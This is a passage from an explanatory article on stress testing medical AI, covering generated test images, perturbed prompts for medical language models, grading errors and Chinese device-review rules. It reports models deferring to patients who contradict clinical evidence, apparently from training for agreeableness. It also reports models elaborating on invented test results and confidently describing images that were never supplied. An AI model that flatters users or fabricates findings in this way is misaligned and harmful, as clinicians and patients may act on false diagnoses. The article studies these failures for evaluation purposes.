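| Radiologist's experience | Fakes spotted, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
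| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Only two of the five radiologists got better at spotting fake images, and one of those two also rejected many more real ones. All five knew they were judging authenticity. They would probably have caught fewer fakes in a clinic, where nobody expects a forgery.

### Changing one feature of a real image

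Stress tests on real X-rays suggested that pneumothorax models rely on chest drains. X-rays of healthy lungs with a drain would give the best evidence, but they are scarce. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) found only 16 in their test set, so they used a diffusion model to remove the pneumothorax from X-rays that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain.

When the diffusion model edited an image using only a caption, removing a drain or a pneumothorax often removed the other too, because the model was trained on 487,680 chest X-rays in which the two tend to appear together. The researchers therefore drew two masks on each image. Inside the "edit" mask, the program follows the new caption, here a phrase that radiologists use for a normal chest X-ray. At each step it predicts the noise with and without the caption and multiplies the difference by 15. Inside the "keep"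 mask, which covers the drain, it restores the original image after every step. Elsewhere it may make slight adjustments to avoid a visible seam. A separate model then compared the change in the image with the change in the caption, and the researchers discarded edits with a poor match.

They used the same method to remove signs of COVID-19. In that experiment, one model's positive training images all came from one source and its negatives all came from another, so it could score well by recognising the source.

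| Finding | Model | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Trained to detect pneumothorax only | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Also trained to outline pneumothorax and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

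The COVID-19 test had 2,774 edited images and the pneumothorax test had 628, all without the disease, so accuracy on them is the same as specificity. The more carefully trained models serve as a control, because they should also have failed if the editing had made the images unreadable or left the disease in place.

The control doesn't rule out every artefact, because a model trained on different data may ignore a trace of editing that misleads the first pneumothorax model. The 16 real X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax provide another check. If the first model labelled only about three of them as free of pneumothorax, that would support the result from the edited images.

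The same paper shows how an image editor can cause a false failure. The researchers added fluid to X-rays of healthy lungs and measured how well a model outlined the lungs, using the Dice score, which is 100 for a perfect match. The model scored 95.5 on the original X-rays and 93.9 after an edit with masks. It scored only 78.9 or 80.1 after edits that relied on a caption alone, because those edits had moved the edges of the lungs and the original outlines no longer applied. A tester who used only the caption method would have wrongly blamed the model for most of that drop.

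General-purpose image generators can now edit medical images from a written request. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used one called Nano Banana to remove side markers and labels from 200 chest X-rays. A pneumonia classifier's AUC barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.967, so the classifier probably did not depend on the markers. Nano Banana then added a small calcified granuloma, a harmless scar, to the 100 normal X-rays. The classifier's average probability for "normal" fell from 0.754 to 0.721, and its AUC fell to 0.957. Both drops are small, and a scarred lung is arguably a little less normal.

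Generated edits to photographs of the retina had larger effects on a model's confidence for some diseases. Adding a moderate mosaic pattern, which occurs naturally in some eyes, lowered its average confidence in central serous chorioretinopathy, a build-up of fluid under the retina, from 0.996 to 0.822. A milder pattern had little effect on its confidence in most other diseases.

### Can a generator show what it has not seen?

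The main objection to generated test cases is that they are least reliable for findings with few real images, which is where testers need them most. A generator trained on two carcinoids can learn only what those two look like. Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) write in *T-SYNTH* that generators can carry over biases in the training data, and cite a study in which GANs failed to reproduce several clinically relevant features of their training images. A generator also can't recover detail that the original scanner didn't record.

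*One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) describes EndoRare, which generates varied images of a rare lesion from a single real image while preserving that image's features. Its developers used the generated images to train classifiers and doctors. As test cases, the images would be weak evidence of how well a model handles the disease in general, because 300 generated carcinoids based on three real tumours would be much closer to three cases than to 300.

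The objection is weaker when a case is rare only because it combines common features. The diffusion model behind RadEdit was trained on many images of chest drains and many of healthy lungs, so it only had to combine the two. Generators are therefore much better suited to producing images of a common nodule in an unusual chest than of a tumour type for which nobody has collected images.

Another solution is to calculate the image from physics, so that no network has to learn it from examples. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* describes a set of simulated mammograms called M-SYNTH. Researchers at the FDA started with 1,200 digital breasts, inserted a spiky mass into half of them, and simulated the path of individual X-ray photons through the tissue. They could include masses of any size or density they could describe, whether or not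 a hospital had an image of one.

They then trained a network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on the simulated ones. Its AUC was lower than that of networks trained on simulated images, but it also found larger and denser masses more easily. This only modestly supports the simulation, since almost any reasonable imitation would make a large mass easier to see than a small one. An earlier trial with the same software is better evidence, because it reproduced the result of a clinical study that had compared two kinds of breast X-ray in hundreds of women.

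Simulations also have gaps, because they contain only the variation that somebody programmed. Wiedeman and colleagues extended the method to 9,000 images, half of them with a lesion, in paired two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions. Their lesions grow according to the stiffness of the surrounding tissue and the supply of oxygen, but still come in only three sizes and three densities. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) compared simulated head CT scans with 1,800 real ones and found almost no similarity in average brightness. The simulated scans clustered tightly, while the real ones varied widely. This may be largely because all 1,000 simulated patients were variations on one digital head.

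Artefacts are easier to handle than missing knowledge, because testers can measure them. Nano Banana puts a watermark on its images, and many of its chest X-rays showed more of the body than real ones do. Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on the uncropped images had an AUC of 0.643 on one set of real X-rays, compared with 0.792 for a model trained on cropped versions. Software under test could react to the same artefacts. Testers can control for this by passing real images through the generator with an instruction to change nothing. If the software's answers still change, the tester knows how much of a later failure to attribute to the generator.

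Generators can also add features that weren't in the prompt. When Peng and colleagues generated ultrasound images of older people's neck arteries, prompts that mentioned only age could produce large plaques or severe narrowing. A test that used those images to measure the effect of age would partly measure the effect of disease.

### Checking a generated case

Testers often begin by asking doctors to tell real from generated images. In *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, three breast specialists viewed 90 real and 90 generated mammograms one at a time and rated their certainty that each was real on a six-level scale, which let the researchers calculate an AUC. In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025), throat specialists reached an AUC of 0.507, about the same as guessing.

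A generated image that looks real can still be an unfair test case. In *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025), a pathologist correctly classified only 18 of 40 images of lymph node tissue as real or synthetic, and called 14 of the 20 real ones synthetic. Across the study, generated images scored about 0.4 points higher for quality than real ones on a five-point scale. The researchers attributed this to uneven staining and preparation damage in the real slides, which the generated ones lacked. Software would probably score better on such clean images than in a laboratory.

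Doctors also have to check that the image matches its label. Peng and colleagues showed an expert pairs of generated ultrasound images and asked which person in each pair had the higher body mass index. The images scored 4.00 out of 5 for plausibility, but the expert chose correctly in 18 pairs and wrongly in 16, and could not decide in another 16. In the team's generated Doppler images, which show blood flow, each part looked reasonable, but the narrowing of the artery did not always match the flow speeds beside it.

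The label check should therefore be blind. A doctor who doesn't know the requested diagnosis reads the image, and if the reading differs from that diagnosis, the tester discards the image or corrects its label. Comments from such readings can also help repair images. An expert found that some generated kidney stones were too round. Peng and colleagues used the expert's comments as editing instructions, and the average plausibility score of the ten worst images rose from 3.10 to 4.30. The expert who made the comments may have rated the edited images more generously.

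Image-quality measures are cheaper than doctors and can cover thousands of images. The most common, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), describes each image by the features that a neural network extracts from it. It then compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the real and generated sets:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A low value means that the two sets are similar overall, but individual images may still be anatomically impossible. Kahaki and colleagues at the FDA built a toolkit that adds other measures. One is coverage, the overlap between the areas that real and generated images occupy on a map of their features. Another is the share of generated images that break at least one rule, such as a limit on the shape of a cell.

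The researchers used this toolkit to compare two collections of generated mammograms with 3,775 American mammograms. The overlap with the American images was 76% of the combined area for images from a diffusion model trained on Swedish data, and 41% for images from a GAN trained on Vietnamese data. The collections differ in generator and population, so the result does not show that diffusion models are better. The researchers set no pass marks because a suitable value depends on the use. They are still studying whether the measures predict how software performs.

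For rare cases, a high similarity score can be a bad sign. If a tester counts any value outside the range of the reference images as a rule violation, a correctly drawn rare tumour may count as one. It is better to compare generated carcinoids with the few real carcinoids available than with a collection of ordinary nodules.

### Do results on generated images carry over?

The most direct check of generated test images is to run several models on them and on comparable real images, and see whether the results agree. Tushar and Rubin (2026), in *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, did this for lung nodules, testing five models that accept images and text on 85,021 generated CT slices and 26,085 real ones. The generator placed the outlines of real nodules in other patients' scans and redrew each slice, so the labels were known from the start.

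| Task | Average rank correlation | Best model on generated data was also best on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a nodule? | 0.98 | 4 of 4 settings |
| How large is it? | 0.98 | 4 of 4 settings |
| Which lobe is it in? | 0.80 | 0 of 4 settings |

The four settings differed in whether a box or outline marked the nodule on the slice. With five models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90, so an average of 0.98 means roughly one swap across all four settings. But the markings appeared only when there was a nodule, so a model could do well by answering "yes" whenever it saw a marking. Only the unmarked slices tested detection. On those, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on generated slices and 0.653 on real ones, where guessing gives 0.50. The agreement is impressive, but the models were too weak to use for screening.

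The lobe task failed because its answer depends on where the nodule sits in the patient's lung, and accuracy varied more with the surrounding scan than with the nodule. A hospital that relied on the generated data to choose a model would have chosen the wrong one every time.

Tushar and Rubin also tested whether the agreement arose because the generated nodules came from the same public collections as the real test scans. They removed the nodules of one collection at a time from the generated data and tested on that collection. The best model still matched in 26 of 28 comparisons for presence and 19 of 28 for size.

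*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* describes a similar check for scanner changes. The researchers trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's machines, then generated versions of the test images that imitated another manufacturer's. They compared the resulting change in performance with the change on real X-rays from the second manufacturer, matched for age and disease. Across 18 results, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple alterations. With both generated and real images, the models did worse on Philips machines and better on the other make.

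The high correlation may come mostly from the difference between the two scanner makes. Kendall's τ, which measures how often two tests agree on which of a pair of results is higher, was 0.49. The 18 results form 153 pairs, and 81 of them compare a result on one make with a result on the other. If the test on generated images ordered all 81 correctly and did no better than chance on the rest, τ would be 81/153 = 0.53. The observed τ is therefore consistent with a test that predicts which scanner change will lower performance but not which model will perform best after the change. When the researchers changed scanner and sex together, τ was 0.83, and by the same calculation, differences between the changes alone could account for up to 0.77.

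Agreement was weaker on mammograms, with a correlation of 0.69. The generated images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated some losses, especially on one older scanner. The method reduces the need for labelled cases. However, the generator was trained on images from every scanner in the study, so the method cannot predict performance on a machine that has produced no images yet.

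### Generated images for training

Most research on generated medical images aims to improve training, and success at that does not show that the images are fit for testing. Poor training images do limited damage if the developer later tests the model on real patients, but poor test images directly affect the reported result, with no later step to correct it.

Classifiers can also learn from generated images that doctors often recognise as fake. A clinician could tell Nano Banana's chest X-rays from real ones 76% of the time, but a classifier trained only on a few hundred of them had an AUC of 0.877 on a large set of real X-rays. Trained on the same number of real images, it reached 0.908. Adding more generated images does not always help. In the throat study, detection was best when generated images added 10% to the training set.

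Makers should not use the same generator for training and test images, because a network trained on its images may learn its quirks and then perform unusually well on its test images. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) report in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* that their edited X-rays can both reveal a classifier's shortcut and help to remove it. After such a repair, a maker needs real cases, or at least images from a different generator, to check whether the shortcut is gone. Chinese review guidance is also stricter about artificially enlarging test sets than training sets.

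## Altered text and missing images: testing medical language models

Editing an X-ray takes an image generator and a doctor to check the result, but a tester can reword a patient's message in seconds. Testers can also alter the patient's details, the answer options or, if the model accepts images, the attached picture. The hard part is deciding how a good model should respond. Mild noise on a scan doesn't change the right answer, but an edit to the text may, and sometimes the best response is to decline to answer.

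| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, spelling mistakes, emotional tone | "Chest feels, like, kind of tight" | Same answer |
| Patient's sex, ethnicity or income | A man with a broken wrist becomes a woman | Same answer, unless the detail affects the medical risk |
| Irrelevant fact | A patient with chest pain mentions a new kitchen | Same answer |
| Patient contradicts the evidence | Patient denies drinking, but liver tests point to alcohol | Same answer |
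| False finding | A blood test that does not exist | Question the finding |
| Replaced option | "None of the other answers" takes the correct option's place | The new option |
| Image of another disease | A collapsed lung instead of pneumonia | New answer |
| Missing or unrelated image | The upload failed | Ask for the right image |

Where the answer should stay the same, testers again use a flip rate, here counted only among answers that were right at first:

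flip rate = correct answers that become wrong after the change / correct answers before it.

### Wording, tone and patient details

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* tests models on 240 written cases, 40 for each of six kinds of change, such as irrelevant detail, emotional language and events told out of order. Judgements about which problem was most urgent held up well, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max each reversing about 5% of their correct answers. GPT-5 did much worse when patients contradicted the evidence, reversing 9 of the 33 answers it had first got right, compared with 2 of 34 for DeepSeek. In one case, blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver disease, and GPT-5 dropped that diagnosis when the patient firmly denied drinking. The researchers suspect that training for agreeable answers made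 it defer to the patient, but they had no version of GPT-5 without such training to compare. Extra training on medical text did not help a small Qwen3 model, which reversed 9 of 33 correct answers before that training and 14 of 28 after it.

The results for emotional language are harder to interpret. GPT-5's score for extracting information fell by 39% when patients told their story emotionally, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 40%. The score depends on how many relevant facts the answer includes, how little else it includes and how short it is. A model that added some comfort for a frightened patient could therefore lose points without missing a fact.

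*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and medical students responded to altered medical cases. The researchers used a small language model to swap or remove the patient's sex, add hedges such as "sort of", or add exclamations. They left out conditions such as ovarian cancer, where sex matters. Four models, all now outdated, and 36 medical students decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed tests or a referral. The researchers concluded that the patient's sex and the style of the text influenced the models more than the students.

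That conclusion depends on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. Mutual information is always low when the original answers hardly vary, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends home management for 2% of patients and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.14 bits, while a student who recommends it for 40% and changes one answer in ten has 0.51 bits. By this measure the student appears more consistent than the model, although the reverse is true.

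In the second experiment, the team turned case descriptions into AI-written doctor–patient conversations and then into summaries, and directly counted changed answers. The students changed their recommendations more often than the models did, and after reading a summary they recommended managing at home over 30% more often. If a summary left out an important symptom, changing the answer would be reasonable, and the models' consistency would not be an advantage.

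In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, each in 33 versions, one without a label and 32 with different social or demographic labels. The labels affected GPT-5's decisions at least as much as they had affected GPT-4o's. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental-health assessment in every case, compared with 41–73% for GPT-4o. A higher rate of depression in some groups could justify more screening, so the right answer need not be the same for every label, but it can hardly justify screening every emergency patient in a group.

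### Planted falsehoods

A busy doctor can copy a wrong test name into a prompt, and a patient can misremember a diagnosis. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 patient descriptions, each containing one invented test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives "renal stormblood rebound echo" as an example. The six models repeated or elaborated on the invention in 50–82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. Setting the models to give their most predictable output made no significant difference.

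In the GPT-5 study, the model accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With one warning prompt, the rate was 7.67% for GPT-5, compared with 23% for GPT-4o in the earlier study. A warning could also make a model reject genuine findings with odd names, such as maple syrup urine disease. A tester should therefore mix real oddities with the invented ones and count how many of the real ones the model rejects.

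Models handle some planted falsehoods well. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) plants false claims in questions from high-risk fields. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 94.7% accuracy on this test after the researchers excluded meaningless responses, and GPT-5 also did consistently well. False claims about a known subject are probably easier to detect than an invented blood test, which may not conflict with anything the model has learned.

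Invented terms make grading easier, because any detailed explanation of a non-existent test is wrong. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used them in 45 of their 100 orthodontic questions, then sorted the errors by the harm they could do. A plain error rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, although a doctor may waste time looking for the first but could injure a patient by following the second.

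### Exam questions with altered options

The best models of 2025 scored close to full marks on ordinary medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four of them answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 Japanese licensing questions correctly, with no significant differences between them. Altered questions can still reveal differences between models that score alike on the original questions.

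In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a common multiple-choice benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
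| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives different models for the middle three losses than the table does. All six models are now obsolete. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Most leading models now reason before answering, so they would probably lose less than GPT-4o did, but that is a guess until someone repeats the test.

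Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop in scores as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. The altered questions may also be harder. To choose "none", a reader has to rule out every other option, whereas on the original question they only have to recognise the right one. Doctors might score lower too, but the team did not test any doctors.

Wrong options also account for much of an exam's difficulty. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without the image. When the team replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%.

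Unlike a patient, an exam question comes with a list of possible answers. As *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out, it also supplies the history and test results that a doctor would have to ask for. An altered question shows more about clinical use if the alteration has a clinical equivalent. Bedi's alteration has one, because a doctor may ask whether a rash is eczema or psoriasis when it is a fungal infection, and a model that always picks from the list will mislead that doctor. Shuffling the options has no clinical equivalent, although it can show that a model has memorised a benchmark.

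### Answers without the image

Image uploads can fail in clinics. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching the images. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers often add to prompts, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The diagnoses it invented were mostly diseases, with heart attacks and skin cancers among the most common.

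Across four models and six benchmarks, accuracy without images averaged 70–80% of accuracy with them. Lucky guesses account for part of this. On MedXpertQA, a medical exam with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 52%. Models can also legitimately answer some questions without the image, because a written patient history can be enough for a diagnosis. But in the same study, a small text-only model trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, so the wording of those questions must have given away many of the answers.

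The researchers' remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 240 of 1,042 questions in a microscopy benchmark. It also deletes fair questions, because if three models guessed among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). All three models answered the remaining questions wrong without the image. With the image, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them, which is below chance. The researchers say such scores are useful only for comparing the models used to filter the questions.

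Besides removing images, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which the team describes as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would give the same answer both times and could be right at most once per question, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it changed its answer to match the new image on at least a third of the questions. The team acknowledges that the new images may also have been harder to read.

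Newer models still answered without images. *Hearsay* (2026) describes tests in which three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude model, invented diagnoses that varied with the patient's demographic details. Wording also mattered. When asked about a "skin mole" in a missing photograph, Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time, but when the researchers changed "mole" to "lesion", it refused every time. Testing only one of these words would have given a misleading impression of the model's safety.

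Models can also give a diagnosis when the relevant part of an image is hidden. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test on 200 images in which the main skin lesion was covered. MedGemma, a small medical model, still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma. When prompted for a description before the diagnosis, it declined to diagnose in 72% of cases.

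Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why models learn to do this. During training, a model that ignores images pays a penalty equal to the information that the image adds to the question:

extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty. If the wording of a yes-or-no question already makes one answer 95% likely, the image can add at most 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. Training data also rarely include a blank image with "I can't see anything" as the correct answer.

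The team therefore trained ten openly available models on such examples, some of them more than once. Before training, the models treated 45–88% of blank or wrong images as if they were the right ones, and afterwards they did so for 3–18%. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. One model was trained four times from different random starts, and the copies wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, so each trained copy needs its own test, as with the retinal models described earlier.

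A separate program can also check the input before the model's answer reaches anyone. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model received an unrelated picture and a question about opacities near the right kidney, and answered that they were probably calcifications. The program compared the image with the question and replaced the answer with a refusal.

### Errors in the grading

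Automatic scoring of multiple-choice answers usually counts a refusal as an error. On Gu's 175 questions, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it often declined to answer, which was the right response. The team's overall robustness score partly penalises this caution, because one of its five components is 1 minus the accuracy lost when the image is removed. Because GPT-5 kept answering, it scores 0.93 on that component and looks more robust than GPT-4o, which scores 0.88.

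How testers count refusals can reverse a comparison between models. In *JMed48k* (2026), which is based on Japanese licensing exams, GPT-5 refused 11.2% of questions when their images were removed, and GPT-5 mini refused 20.3%. If refusals count as wrong, removing the images lowers the two models' scores by about the same amount, 22.9 points for GPT-5 and 23.1 for GPT-5 mini. If testers leave refusals out, GPT-5 loses more, 17.0 points compared with 12.2.

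Testers often use another language model to judge longer answers, but this judge can miss an error if it sees only part of the output. In the condition of *Hearsay* where demographic details mattered most, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with text that acknowledged the missing image, but the model still filled in the diagnosis field. A judge that read only the text would pass these answers, even though hospital software that read only the field would record a disease.

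A judge also needs a description of the model's input. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge a caption of the image the model received, so that a model did not lose marks for correctly describing a wrong image. They checked the judge against 420 human labels. The two human annotators disagreed on 13 of 140 blank images but on 46 of 140 wrong images of the right type, so the human labels for those wrong images were uncertain.

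Judge errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If a model errs 60% of the time, the measured error rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 56%, close to the true rate. If a better model errs 5% of the time, the measured rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%, nearly double the true rate. Testers can correct for this if they have measured the judge's two error rates on cases graded by people.

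Human graders are not always consistent either. SAIAS's *Test methods for medical large-scale model application* (2025), a standard from Shanghai's AI industry association, calls for human scoring of robustness tests and sets a minimum kappa of 0.8 for expert scoring. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. The medical students in the MedPerturb study reached only 0.2–0.4 when judging whether a patient needed a visit, tests or neither. Open questions about what to do next may therefore have no single right answer for a model to keep when the text is altered.

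Marking only the final answer can misjudge a model's reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* includes one case in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer and another in which partly correct reasoning led to a wrong one.

### Different answers to the same question

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 cases right and picks at random between a right and a wrong answer on the other 20. It gets about 90 right. If the tester repeats the questions unchanged, about 5 of those 90 answers become wrong, a flip rate of 5.6%. The 5% flip rates for urgency could therefore be due to chance alone.

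One remedy is to ask the original questions twice and subtract the flip rate between those two runs from the flip rate for the altered questions. Another is to count recoveries, wrong answers that become right. Chance alone produces about as many recoveries as flips, so an excess of flips suggests harm. The small Qwen3 model had 9 flips and 2 recoveries when patients contradicted the evidence. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 6.5% of the time, so the evidence of harm is suggestive but not strong.

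Small changes in score are easy to overinterpret. When GPT-5 answered 175 questions without the images, it got 10 fewer right after Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, which they attributed to reliance on superficial patterns. With the images, it got 8 more right after the shuffle, which they thought was probably chance. If a change of 8 could be chance, the drop of 10 is only weak evidence that the model relies on such patterns.

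*A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* reports the average and spread of scores over five trials with shuffled options. That spread combines the effect of option order with ordinary variation between runs, and separating the two would require several runs with the same order. The Shanghai standard calls for at least three runs when people judge the answers, but only one when a program can score them. One run of a large test is enough to estimate average accuracy but not to tell which answers are unstable. For patient safety, a tester could also report the share of cases that the model gets right every time. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the model will get only about 73% of cases right in all three runs.

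### Clinicians who try to break the model

All the tests described so far use changes planned in advance. In red teaming, clinicians instead question a model freely and try to make it fail. They can follow up on a weak answer, add pressure over several messages, or combine a rare drug with a misleading history, which lets them find failures that no prepared list covers. Sharma and colleagues used a more structured version of this idea, collecting 32 cases to provoke errors.

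Adversarial testing by doctors finds failures but doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. If 50 doctors each ask 20 questions meant to cause errors and find 80 dangerous answers, the failure rate is 8%. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, or higher if patients make mistakes that doctors don't think of. Comparing two models is also difficult. Questions that doctors refined against one model target its weaknesses, so another model may do better on them without being safer. Replaying a whole conversation doesn't solve this, because the second model may answer the first message differently, and the doctor's next message may no longer make sense.

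Red teaming works best as a source of ideas for controlled tests. A doctor who catches a model explaining a blood test that doesn't exist has found a fault but cannot tell how common it is. A tester can then plant 300 invented findings in test cases, as Omar and colleagues did, and run the same cases on each new version of the model.

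## China's review guidance, which names both tests

A maker can choose which of these tests to run during development, but it needs a regulator's approval to sell the product. China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) regulates medical devices, and its Center for Medical Device Evaluation (CMDE) reviews applications. Software that detects lesions is in Class III, the highest of three risk classes. The review guideline for one such product, lung nodule software, lists both stress testing and adversarial testing.

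The CMDE issued its general guideline for AI medical devices, *人工智能医疗器械注册审查指导原则* (notice No. 8 of 2022), on 9 March 2022 with an emphasis on generalisation, according to Zhou's *Analysis of China's Guidelines for Registration Review of AI Medical Devices*. Applicants must submit descriptions of their algorithms, software life cycle records and their rules for handling data, according to the legal guide *Healthcare AI 2025* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Other guidelines cover single products. The one for software that helps detect lung nodules on CT, *肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则*, refers makers to the general guideline for how to divide their scans into sets and what to submit about each algorithm, and adds guidance specific to nodules.

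### From robustness to two named tests

Before 2022, makers worked from *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, the 2019 review points for deep-learning decision software. These required them to evaluate false negatives, false positives, repeatability, reproducibility and robustness on the test set. They also had to analyse how much performance depended on the scanner, its settings, the mix of diseases and the features of the lesion. Makers of imported software had to consider differences in ethnicity, disease patterns and clinical practice, and run a trial in China if their evidence was inconclusive. The document contains no procedure for measuring robustness and does not mention stress tests.

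The guidance has more detail on data augmentation, which means making extra copies of cases by flipping, rotating, scaling or filtering them. Makers could augment the training and tuning sets when a type of case was scarce. They were discouraged from augmenting the test set, and had to analyse the effect and the risk if they did. Augmenting the test set can make a result look more precise than it is. If software finds 90 of 100 nodules, the 95% interval is about 6 percentage points either side of 90%. If the maker adds three flipped copies of each scan and the software finds 360 of 400, the same formula gives about 3 points either side, although no new patient has entered the test.

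The 2019 rules were strictest for evaluation databases, which outside institutions build so that makers can test finished software on scans they have never seen. The rules banned augmentation in these databases. Each database had to follow the real pattern of the disease, and each test used a random sample in the same proportions. Where ethics rules permitted, a database could include a suitable share of adversarial samples to assess robustness.

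Testing on altered samples is compatible with the ban on augmentation if those samples are scored separately, because they then measure robustness and do not inflate the main result. Pooling them with the ordinary samples would distort that result. For example, if 10% of the samples are adversarial, and the software finds 95% of the nodules on ordinary scans and 50% on adversarial ones, the pooled figure is 90.5%, which describes neither group.

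Such a database is also a poor stress set, because a test drawn from it may include few rare cases. If one in 500 of its scans shows a rare tumour, a test that draws 1,000 scans will include about two with that tumour.

Other rules for these databases help reduce the problem of reused test cases. The database must stay closed, hold far more scans than any one test uses, and have some of its scans replaced regularly. The retired scans can go into public collections, but a public collection cannot serve as an evaluation database, since anyone may have trained a model on it.

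The table shows how far three of the documents go.

| Document | Robustness | Adversarial test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 review points for decision software | Required | Not named, but adversarial samples allowed in evaluation databases | Not named |
| Lung nodule guideline | Listed | Named, in brackets after robustness | Named |
| Review points for AI in MRI systems | Required | Not named | Not named |

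The MRI review points cover software that cleans up or speeds up images, plans the scan, or measures organs and lesions. Much of it never suggests a diagnosis, which may explain the lighter wording. But noise-removal software can erase a small lesion, and testing it on rare cases would be a good way to find out whether it does.

### What makers of nodule software have to test

The nodule guideline lists six quality characteristics of an algorithm: generalisation, robustness (adversarial testing), stress testing, repeatability, consistency and efficiency. It does not define adversarial testing or stress testing, and it does not set the number of cases or the kind and strength of alteration. The maker does have to describe and justify its test methods.

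The adversarial test could therefore be mild. A maker might add a little random noise to its scans or search for the worst-case perturbation, and the results could differ as much as they did in the pathology experiment described earlier. The 2019 review points list a related danger under cybersecurity, "data contamination", which is an attack that tampers with the input. Nodule software makers also submit a cybersecurity file, so a maker could plausibly put a worst-case test there and a noise test under robustness.

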